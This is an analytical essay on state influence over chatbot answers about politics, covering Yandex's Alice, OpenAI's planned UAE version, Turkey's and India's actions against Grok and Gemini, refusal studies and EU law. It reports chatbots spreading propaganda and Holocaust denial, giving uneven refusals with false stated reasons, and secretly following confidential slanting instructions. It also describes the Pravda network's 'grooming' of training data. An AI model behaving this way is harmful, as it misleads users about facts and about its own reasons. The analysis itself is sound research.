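A user who asks Alice in Russian who started the war is told that Ukraine did, with Western backing, and hears about a "coup d'état in 2014". Samokhodskyi writes that Alice also told Russian speakers that the Bucha massacre was staged and that Kyiv has a Nazi government. A user who asks about the start of the war in English will most likely get no answer, and one who asks in Ukrainian may not get one either. The English speaker at least knows that Alice is withholding something, while the Russian speaker gets a confident answer and no sign that Alice treats other languages differently. Experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that Chinese models also refuse openly more often in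 English.

Alice also replaced one of its answers while it was on the screen, which Euronews described as self-censoring. As with DeepSeek's app, this suggests a filter outside the model. The cause of the Russian answers is harder to identify, because slanted training text, post-training or a hidden system prompt could each have produced them, and an outsider sees only the replies.

### How much seven questions can prove

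The difference in refusals between English and Russian is unlikely to be due to chance. If six refusals fell at random among the 14 replies in those languages, all six would be in the same language about once in 200 times. The propaganda rate is much less certain. Even with a random sample of questions about the war, six bad answers out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. Samokhodskyi instead chose narratives that the Kremlin promotes, so the 86% doesn't describe Alice's answers on politics in general.

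A chatbot can also give different replies to the same question. *Stochastic lies*, an earlier audit of how Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat handled Russian disinformation about the war, found that their outputs varied and that the three chatbots differed greatly from one another. A single run can miss this variation, and its results can become outdated if Yandex then changes a filter or a prompt.

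Samokhodskyi writes that his audit isn't meant to prove intent or show causes. The evidence doesn't establish whether officials' complaints in 2024 about the chatbot's silence led Yandex to teach Alice the official line. The dates fit that explanation, but the complaints, the refusal study of 2025 and the audit of 2026 used different questions and methods, and possibly different versions of the product. To test the explanation, someone would have to put the same questions to successive versions of Alice.

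There is even less evidence about GigaChat, which Policy Genome didn't include. Ukraine Crisis Media Center says that both GigaChat and YandexGPT consistently evaded questions about Crimea and Bucha in tests, but it gives no figures, and its claim about YandexGPT conflicts with Samokhodskyi's Russian-language results.

Alice does not always favour Moscow. In July 2026 Russia Matters, a project at Harvard University, asked chatbots from several countries who was winning the war. Alice, Claude, DeepSeek and France's Mistral answered that it was a stalemate. Only the Ukrainian chatbot answered that Russia had the advantage.

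## The ChatGPT version planned for the United Arab Emirates

Yandex and DeepSeek are subject to their own governments, whereas the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has turned to an American developer that promises its users balanced answers. On 6 February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, to adapt ChatGPT for the UAE government's use. The adapted version would use the local dialect, reflect the local political outlook and follow the country's limits on speech. The global ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE and would tell users when the law blocked an answer.

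Semafor relied partly on OpenAI officials and partly on unnamed sources, so it matters which details OpenAI has put in writing. OpenAI published a statement on localisation the same day, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which doesn't mention the UAE or G42. In it, OpenAI writes that AI should use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". This is consistent with an assistant that speaks Gulf Arabic and observes Emirati speech law, but it doesn't confirm that the assistant would have the political outlook Semafor described, which is the most troubling part of the report.

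OpenAI's business in Abu Dhabi has since grown. On 2 November 2026 the emirate's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the two sides signed agreements, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). The four agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that a first pilot uses AI to help check applications to import food, while officials keep the final decision. G42 is still involved, at least in the energy agreement with the oil company Adnoc, which Gnana (2026) described in *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*.

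According to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior Abu Dhabi official said that the partnership began early in 2026. That matches the date of Semafor's report, but it doesn't show that the two projects are the same. Software that checks food imports rarely needs to handle political topics. It is unclear whether the chatbot that Semafor described has launched or ever will.

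### The offer to governments

OpenAI has been offering governments adapted versions of ChatGPT since May 2025. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) proposed to help partner countries build data centres, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT and set up a fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI planned to start with ten countries or regions and coordinate the work with the US government.

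OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI" and as an alternative to authoritarian AI. Its definition of democratic AI included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The UAE's rulers inherit their positions and the country has no political parties, so an assistant that adopted its government's political outlook would fit this description badly. The rest of the offer, such as the local data centres, does not conflict with it.

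### What localisation may change

In its localisation statement, OpenAI promises users of its own consumer products that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". Under this promise, ChatGPT could use an Emirati ruler's full title and answer in Gulf Arabic, but it could not leave out a controversy to please the government.

OpenAI also promises that if the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will say in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without disclosing the information itself. A general notice on a website would not be enough. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds because of the law. An omission marked this way is in effect a partial refusal, since the user knows that the answer is incomplete.

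These promises are hard to combine, because removing an important fact to comply with the law changes the substance of the answer, even if ChatGPT clearly marks the gap. In the October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) dealt with this by stating that localisation should never override any principle above the level of a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The objective point of view rule is one level above a guideline, so the exception applies to it. The sentence about substance and balance in the 2026 statement has no such exception, but OpenAI's promise to mark legally required omissions implies that it allows some. The most likely reading is that a government can change the facts in a consumer product only through its laws, and only if the user is told.

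Much then depends on what counts as a legal requirement. A statute or a court order clearly does, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a warning from a ministry would. If a speech law is vague, OpenAI may also leave out more than a court would require, as cautious Chinese developers may do.

The October 2026 edition probably keeps the exception, because it belongs to the commitments called the red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged. The detailed rule on marking omissions is in another part of the Spec, so his finding doesn't show whether OpenAI kept it. According to Newsroom America, the new edition also has the assistant follow relevant social norms by default. This mostly means good manners, but where people avoid criticising the ruler in public, an assistant could treat silence as good manners too. It would then be omitting criticism out of politeness rather than to comply with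 the law, so it would have no legal omission to mark.

### Which promises cover a government version

OpenAI's red-line principles fall into two groups. The first applies to every use of its models. OpenAI says it will not allow them to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. It also commits to protecting privacy. The principles in the second group cover only the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models, and organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions for their members, to follow these principles too, but doesn't require them to.

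| Commitment | OpenAI's consumer ChatGPT | An organisation's subscription, or a service built by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance or scaled manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Localisation doesn't override objectivity | Yes, with an exception for legal compliance | Encouraged |
| OpenAI never uses system messages to compromise objectivity | Yes | Not promised |
| The assistant marks what the law makes it omit | Yes | Yes in the 2025 Spec, for "local deployments"; the 2026 statement promises it only for consumer products |

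A version for the UAE government's use seems to belong in the right-hand column, as either a subscription for officials or a service that G42 builds. If OpenAI itself offered the adapted version to the public, the stronger promises would apply. The terms aren't public, and the name "ChatGPT" doesn't show which kind of product this is, because OpenAI uses it for both.

OpenAI defends the weaker promises by saying that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. In the UAE, this would be true as long as the government allowed the global ChatGPT, which Semafor reported would remain available. Even then, people who have to use a government assistant at work or to get a permit may come to rely on it for other questions too.

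The last row of the table shows a discrepancy in where the duty to mark omissions applies. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes the duty in its rule on complying with local law, which covers local deployments in general, but its 2026 statement lists it under consumer products. The statement also describes the Spec's rules as applying everywhere, so it is more natural to read the duty as covering all local deployments, but a government that wanted unmarked omissions could argue that it covers only consumer products. If the duty does cover all local deployments, OpenAI could switch the marking off but G42 could not, because the rule is at the System level.

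Even the broader reading covers only what the law requires, and a political outlook is a customer's instruction, not a legal requirement. OpenAI generally lets developers replace the objective point of view with another one, even if users may not know. The 2025 Spec offers some protection, since the assistant must not quietly follow an instruction in a way that misleads the user. In OpenAI's example, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The assistant should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the figure in kilometres.

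But this protection doesn't apply if the developer explicitly marks the instruction as confidential. In such cases, OpenAI would rather the assistant refuse than lie, but would rather it lie than reveal confidential information. A government could therefore tell its assistant to present the official view of a dispute and to keep that instruction secret. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity gives way only to explicit instructions so that any shift stays "transparent and legible". The shift is visible to users who give the instruction themselves, but if a government gives it secretly, only the government can see the shift.

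The ban on manipulation might still stop the most ambitious projects. The ban, one of OpenAI's Root rules, covers content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. One example is a request for ways to turn Indian voters against their government, so a whole country's voters can count as a target. An instruction to make Emiratis more loyal to their rulers would seem to break the same rule, even though it favours the government.

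An instruction that only tells the assistant to answer from the government's point of view is harder to classify. OpenAI's affirmative action example shows that it doesn't count every undisclosed viewpoint as manipulation. It hasn't said how many people such an assistant must reach before the manipulation becomes "scaled". OpenAI would also have to judge a government with which it has just signed four agreements.

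OpenAI points out that the Spec describes only the model, not the rest of the system, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement. This further limit applies to every product. If G42 ran its own filter on the service, the filter could delete an entire reply, including any notice that the model had left something out. The user would then see nothing, even though the model had followed the Spec.

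### The Estonian pilot

OpenAI's one named example of localisation is much less controversial. In Estonia, OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching approaches, as part of ChatGPT Edu, its product for educational institutions. A pupil who asks for help with fractions might get the method Estonian teachers use, in the order they teach it. The pupil loses nothing by this and can still ask for another method.

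Curricula are political too. Every history syllabus selects some events over others, and Estonian and Russian schools teach the Soviet annexation of 1940 very differently. But a syllabus mainly determines what an assistant should be able to explain. It need not stop the assistant from answering a pupil who asks how Russian historians see the same event. If the Estonian ministry asked for such answers to be blocked, the pilot would begin to resemble what Semafor described in the UAE.

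ChatGPT Edu is also sold to institutions, so it appears to fall under the weaker promises, like a government version in Abu Dhabi. The Estonian pilot is less worrying because the request is modest, but OpenAI's rules for this kind of product would allow a more intrusive request.

### A question about the rulers' critics

Suppose a resident of Abu Dhabi asks what human rights organisations say about the trials of people who criticised the country's rulers. A balanced answer would give the organisations' accusations and the government's reply. But the UAE's 2021 law on rumours and cybercrimes makes it an offence to publish material online that damages the reputation of the state or its rulers. Suppose also that OpenAI's lawyers decide the law covers the accusations but not the charges and verdicts.

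On the consumer ChatGPT, the resident would read about the charges, the verdicts and perhaps the government's position. The reply would also include a notice, for example that ChatGPT had left out criticism by human rights organisations because Emirati law restricts statements that harm the state's reputation. The resident would not learn what the organisations had said, but would know what to look for. A vaguer notice, such as "some political content is unavailable for legal reasons", would be much less useful. OpenAI requires the assistant to name the type of information removed and the reason, but doesn't say how specific the notice must be. The government might object to the notice, since every reader would learn from it that the state suppresses criticism.

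If a government version followed the 2025 rule on local law, the resident should see the same notice. The rule also requires the assistant to avoid undermining users' ability to form informed opinions. The question was about the accusations, so a long account of the government's position with one line about missing content might violate that requirement. A short refusal that gave the legal reason would probably comply better.

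The assistant would answer differently if the government asked it to reflect the government's outlook rather than to comply with a law. It might reply that the courts convicted the defendants of security offences after fair trials, and that foreign organisations rely on biased sources. It would not add a notice that something had been left out, because no law had required an omission. If the resident asked whether it had instructions on the subject and the government had marked them confidential, the assistant would decline to say.

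Post-training could produce the same reply without any instruction. The promise to mark omissions works only if the assistant can detect them. A model that has learnt the official account as the ordinary answer may not detect that anything is missing, even if OpenAI's rule on marking remains in force. The resident could still discover the difference by asking the global ChatGPT the same question, but would first need a reason to doubt the answer they had.

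## Turkey, India and chatbot answers about national leaders

The version of ChatGPT planned for the UAE would let a government state its wishes before users asked any questions. Turkey and India instead reacted to answers that foreign assistants had already given about their leaders. In Turkey the answers were mostly vulgar insults, while in India the assistant had repeated a political judgement.

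### Turkey's orders against Grok

On 9 July 2025 an Ankara court blocked about 50 posts by Grok, xAI's chatbot, which praised Hitler that same week. UNB, citing the pro-government channel A Haber, reported that Grok had made vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother in reply to users on X. The Ankara prosecutor's office also complained of offensive statements about the Prophet Muhammad and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, according to the Turkish news site bianet.

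Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation under laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The court used Turkey's internet law to block the posts, ruling that they threatened public order. It is unclear whom the prosecutors could charge, since a chatbot cannot be imprisoned and users had prompted the remarks. Gönenç Gürkaynak, one of X's lawyers in Turkey, said he could not have predicted that Grok would face criminal prosecution, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*.

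Turkey's transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said the country had not banned Grok as a whole but would if necessary, although some outlets reported a ban. Grok was still accessible the following week, when Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) appeared. Grok's replies on X are public posts, so a court can order X to hide them just as it would a person's posts. Hiding them doesn't change the model, which could produce the same insult in its next reply.

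xAI did not respond publicly to the ruling. Several reports quoted a post from Grok's account about removing inappropriate posts and banning hate speech. But that post appeared the day before the court order and concerned the wider controversy, as the Stockholm Center for Freedom makes clear. Global Voices also asked Grok itself, which guessed that its makers would comply "just enough" to keep it running. A chatbot's guess is no evidence of its owner's policy.

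A second order that September covered Grok's whole X account and was issued under an article of the internet law that allows blocking for national security and public order, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account, citing national security*. Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*, dated the first report of the order to 11 September and noted that nobody yet knew which court had issued it. X had not carried out the order when bianet published *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*.

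Turkish readers lost little when the first order hid abuse about a politician's mother, but prosecutors can use a law against insulting the president against much more than abuse. Reuters reported that critics say Turkey often uses the law to stifle dissent, while the government says it protects the dignity of the office. According to Global Voices, a court fined the journalist Furkan Karabay in the same month as the first order for social media posts it considered insulting to the president. The September order doesn't distinguish between insult and judgement. If X enforced it, users in Turkey would lose Grok's public answers about the economy and football as well as its insults.

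### India's dispute over Gemini

In February 2024 an X user asked Google's Gemini whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, called the answer a direct violation of India's rules for online platforms, Tech Policy Press reported. He also wrote that being unreliable did not exempt an AI platform from Indian law.

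Gemini's sentence attributes the accusation to experts instead of making it, so it isn't plainly false. It isn't abuse either. Whether the accusation is right is a matter of political judgement. If Gemini left out what Modi's defenders say, its answer was not balanced, and adding their case would have fixed it.

The ministry's response was much broader. On 1 March it issued an advisory asking platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to users in India. The advisory also told platforms to label synthetic media and text, and not to permit bias, discrimination or threats to the integrity of elections. PTI's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling* (2024) noted that the advisory came days after the Gemini controversy. Three days after the advisory, Chandrasekhar posted that only large platforms, not start-ups, would need permission, according to MySmartPrice.

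On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version no longer required platforms to get permission or submit status reports, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Platforms now had to ensure that people did not use their AI models to produce unlawful content, and had to label untested or unreliable models before offering them to the public. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the quick withdrawal as a sign of agility. But the ministry may have just written the first version in a hurry, since terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet" had no uniform definition.

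Replacing the permission requirement with a label made a large difference to users. A company that needs a ministry's permission to launch a model has a reason to soften the model's answers about the prime minister in advance. A label reading "this model may be unreliable" leaves the answers unchanged and gives users a reason to check them.

### Refusals before any complaint

Developers might hold back even without a permission rule, if orders like Turkey's make them wary. In July 2026 Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reported on a study that seemed to show this, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Nic Suzor, a Board member, led the study with Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver of the Board's staff. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Meta funds the Board through a trust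 it doesn't control, and had no role in the research, although one of its models was tested.

In March 2026 the researchers put seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, and two were for material that justified or satirised violence. Each request concerned a leader, an office, an institution or the government in one of ten places. In five of them, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers made each request five times, in English, and collected 13,524 replies.

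The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. There was no such gap for the other requests. For both groups, the models refused 41% of the opinion questions and more than 90% of the requests involving violence.

The Euronews headline is therefore a little misleading. Three of the five permissive places are Chile, Japan and Taiwan. The models were less likely to write material against restrictive governments, but those that gave opinions were more likely to recommend supporting permissive ones.

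The averages also hide large differences between models. The Board spells out both refusal rates for eight of them:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

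Of the two Google models, only Gemini 3 Pro refused, but one would expect both to refuse if Google had held back for fear of foreign governments. The results for Turkey fit that explanation even less well. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers requested against Erdoğan by name. Turkey's orders don't seem to have made Grok 4 Fast more cautious either. Although a Turkish court had acted against Grok eight months earlier, the model never refused a flyer against anyone, and none of its 60 opinions about Turkey's leaders and institutions was favourable.

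Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the largest gap. It refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, sometimes saying that it didn't make such material about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Anthropic's bias test could not have detected this gap because it centred on American politics.

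Users can see these refusals, but the explanation they were given was false. Someone who believes the assistant treats all leaders alike has no reason to suspect that one gets special treatment. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, company policy or government pressure has affected a reply, and to identify the country and restriction involved. The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the study and got no immediate replies, according to Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

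### What models leave out about politicians

A model can also answer a question about a leader but leave out the worst of the leader's record. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, the 2025 study by Noels and colleagues that found high refusal rates in Russian assistants, also measured such omissions. The researchers used the prompt "tell me about" to ask 14 models about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages per model. They counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as a crime the person was accused of or a contribution to human rights.

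Wenxiaoyan, an assistant from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to discuss politicians born in China but often left out information. The evidence for this pattern is limited, however, because the models agreed on an accusation or on credit for opposing a crime for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures. Claude and YandexGPT also had high omission rates. All three models tended to write shorter answers, which leave out more of everything. The standard for omissions is also debatable, because most of the models used to determine what was worth mentioning were Western.

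Noels and colleagues found that Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, which conflicts with the Oversight Board's finding on refusals. Google seems to have worried more about controversy at home than about offending foreign rulers. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. The developers have since replaced these 2024 models.

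### Explanations other than fear of governments

Concern for the user's safety could explain part of the Oversight Board's result. The flyer request first said there was a protest in the country concerned, and carrying a flyer against the crown prince through Riyadh is dangerous. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive countries. The models also refused to write flyers more often than limericks, much as the Chinese models tested by Liu and colleagues more often refused requests that involved organising others.

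The Oversight Board argues that the refusals would also affect someone in Brisbane protesting against events in China or Saudi Arabia. It sent its requests from an Australian internet address, but each request described a protest inside the country concerned. A request for a flyer to hand out in Brisbane would have been a better test, because a model that refuses only for safety reasons should write it.

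Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Neither safety nor local law easily explains these refusals, since Taiwan doesn't punish criticism of its leaders. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive.

The balance of critical and favourable text in the training data is another possible cause. Waight and colleagues' comparison, which included Turkey and India, linked low press freedom to more favourable answers in a country's own language. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they report that the link remained when they repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5, but that they found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the models. The effect could be strongest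 in languages with little text from other sources. State media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

But the Oversight Board asked its questions in English, a language with plenty of criticism of Xi Jinping, and at least one model had clearly learned from such criticism. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on whether to support the authorities in a restrictive country, it answered no, nearly always because of human rights. It still refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi. A shortage of critical text can't explain those refusals, so post-training is the more probable cause.

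Training text and post-training may also combine to cause refusals. English-language news about Thailand often reports prosecutions for insulting the king, so a model can learn that criticising him is illegal. If its developer then trains it to avoid helping with illegal acts, it may refuse to write such criticism for users in any country. Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all its replies about the Thai and Cambodian kings, although a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of the real cause. If this explanation is right, Thailand's prosecutions have restricted what an American assistant will write for users abroad, without any request from the Thai government to Google.

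## European Union law on manipulation, illegal speech and foreign propaganda

European law pursues several aims at once, whereas Turkey and India moved against particular answers about their leaders. The EU's AI Act forbids systems that manipulate people, whatever the subject. National criminal laws forbid certain statements, such as denial of the Holocaust. EU sanctions ban the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, so a chatbot that quotes them may be breaking the law. A rule against deceiving users has little in common with a ban on a broadcaster, although American officials often condemn European rules as censorship without distinguishing between them.

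### The AI Act and manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if this leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

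Article 5 probably prohibits a companion chatbot from playing on a lonely man's fear of abandonment until he hands over his savings, but probably not from giving him a slanted history of the war in Ukraine. The history might leave him with false beliefs, but Article 5 requires a decision and significant harm, and most people who read about a war decide nothing as a result. If the slant changed his vote, a court would have to answer the awkward question of whether that counts as harm.

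The ban applies to public authorities as well as companies, so a European ministry that commissioned a manipulative assistant for its own citizens would break the law. Chinese and Russian rules on chatbots, by contrast, mostly protect the state's position. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could try to interpret "national security" broadly, but the word "exclusively" would make it hard to exempt a chatbot open to the public.

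Article 50, on transparency, requires that people be "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images and sound so that software can detect them. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although amendments that entered into force a few days earlier postponed other parts of the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the only delay within Article 50 was for systems already on the market, which had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement. Two new prohibitions were added to Article 5 on the same date.

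The EU rushed the amendments through so that they would take effect before the original August deadline for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These systems include AI intended to influence how people vote. Developers of high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight.

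None of these transparency duties would help a user spot a slanted answer. A European who asks a Chinese model about Tiananmen Square could see a correct notice that the reply comes from a machine, even if the reply leaves out the massacre. OpenAI has promised to indicate what ChatGPT omits because of local law, which Article 50 does not require.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the problem more directly. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must assess their most powerful models for four named risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.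 Because this description includes beliefs, it covers people who have been misled but haven't yet acted. The code also stresses influence that people can't reasonably detect.

The code addresses the danger that a model gives someone the means to manipulate a population. It asks companies to test for that danger and reduce it to a level they judge acceptable. It doesn't ask them to check whether everyday answers about politics are balanced, so a model with a steady, moderate slant could pass.

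### Holocaust denial and the case against Grok

The AI Act doesn't list opinions or facts that a chatbot may not state. Such bans are found in national law. France, Germany and other member states make it a crime to deny the Holocaust, and a 2008 EU decision requires every member state to punish public incitement to racial hatred.

In November 2025 Grok wrote in a widely shared French post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for disinfection against typhus and not for mass murder. It later posted corrections, and its answers about Auschwitz appeared accurate when the Associated Press tested it. The Paris prosecutor's office added the posts to a cybercrime investigation into X that it had opened earlier in the year over fears that foreign powers could use X's algorithm to interfere in French affairs.

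In February 2026 investigators searched X's offices in Paris. Prosecutors said they aimed to make X comply with French law (Associated Press, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*). Musk did not attend a voluntary interview on 20 April (Turki, 2026, *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*). In May investigating judges took over the case, and the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation (Reuters, 2026, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*). By then the case had expanded to include sexual deepfakes and suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images, so it may end without settling who is responsible for a chatbot's Holocaust denial.

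Musk has called the investigation politically motivated. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that at the end of August Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was using a forthcoming book about her struggle with Musk to call for him to be placed under formal investigation. Publishing a book about a live case raises doubts about a prosecutor's detachment and makes Musk's charge harder to dismiss. But the decision to place him under formal investigation belongs to the judges, who had apparently not done so.

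Users lose very little when the law stops a chatbot from denying the Holocaust. The murders at Auschwitz are a settled fact, and OpenAI and Anthropic already want their models to state settled facts plainly. The French law also allows a chatbot to explain what deniers claim and how historians have refuted them, which is what a curious or half-persuaded user most needs. Turkey's law on insulting the president, by contrast, protects a serving politician and can apply to true statements and fair opinions.

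Hate speech laws carry more risk for ordinary political discussion than bans on Holocaust denial do. Courts can easily identify a denial of the gas chambers, but incitement depends on wording, audience and context. A company that wants to avoid legal trouble might train its model to be evasive about immigration or Islam in general, and a user in Lyon would get a vaguer answer than French law requires.

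### Whether the ban on RT covers chatbots

The sanctions on Russian media apply to outlets rather than particular statements. Since March 2022, Article 2f of the EU's main sanctions regulation against Russia has prohibited operators from broadcasting any content from the listed outlets or helping others to do so. The ban covers even accurate content, such as an RT weather report. The regulation doesn't prohibit others from expressing the same opinions as the outlets. A French columnist may argue that NATO provoked the war, and a chatbot may set out that argument in its own words.

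The rules don't mention chatbots, but they come close to describing them. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) interprets "broadcast" as distributing content by any means, including online, and lists search engines, social media and caching services as examples of what the ban covers.

In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice widened the ban further. German prosecutors had charged three people in connection with a website financed by voluntary donations, and the court had to decide whether they counted as "operators" (CJEU, *R v Staatsanwaltschaft Saarbrücken*, 2026). It ruled that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, whether or not they do it as a business. The ruling contradicted the Commission's earlier guidance (Global Sanctions, *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833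 broadcast prohibition*, 2026), and the Commission rewrote that guidance two weeks later.

On this reading, a chatbot that prints passages from RT or links to its site for users in Paris very likely breaks the ban. A chatbot that tells a user what RT claims about a battle, and adds that other sources disagree, is easier to defend. The European Commission lets journalists use extracts in good faith to show readers what the outlets say. Chatbot users can have the same legitimate interest in that information, but the Commission has not said whether the allowance covers AI. The hardest case is a model that repeats an RT story from its training text without naming a source, because the company and the user may not know where the story came from.

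Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, tested compliance in June and August 2026. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised articles from the banned outlets, gave links and quoted excerpts, often without mentioning the sanctions, according to The Insider. Google's Gemini and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, refused at first but provided the material when the testers repeated the request. Meta AI refused throughout, so companies evidently can comply. RSF wants the Commission to act against the other companies.

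RSF is a press freedom group, so its call for stricter enforcement of a media ban is odd. Its testers had asked for RT's material, and a user who does that already knows the source and can weigh it accordingly. Users face a greater risk when they ask a neutral question and the chatbot draws on RT without telling them.

### How often chatbots pass on Russian propaganda

Russia gets around the ban through the Pravda network, which republishes material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network produces no original content, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It had about 150 sites when NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, described it in March 2025. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people. Researchers use the term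 "grooming" for flooding the web with false claims so that language models learn them in training or find them when they search. A year later the network was still carrying sanctioned content, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), although by then the EU had sanctioned at least 69 people and 17 organisations connected with Russian media.

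NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit carried out that April, found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. Its researchers collected 416 answers by putting each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from several accounts. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

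All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow questions, such as those about particular laboratories in Armenia. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They see little sign of successful grooming.

That conclusion is only partly convincing. A propagandist who wants to mislead chatbots has good reason to write about subjects that nobody else covers, so grooming can work by exploiting data voids. The audit also couldn't determine whether Pravda's text had changed the models in training, and experiments by Waight and colleagues show that text from Chinese state media can do so. Still, the distinction between data voids and grooming affects the remedy, because good reporting on a neglected subject would fill the gap, whereas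 blocking Pravda's sites would leave it open to the next network.

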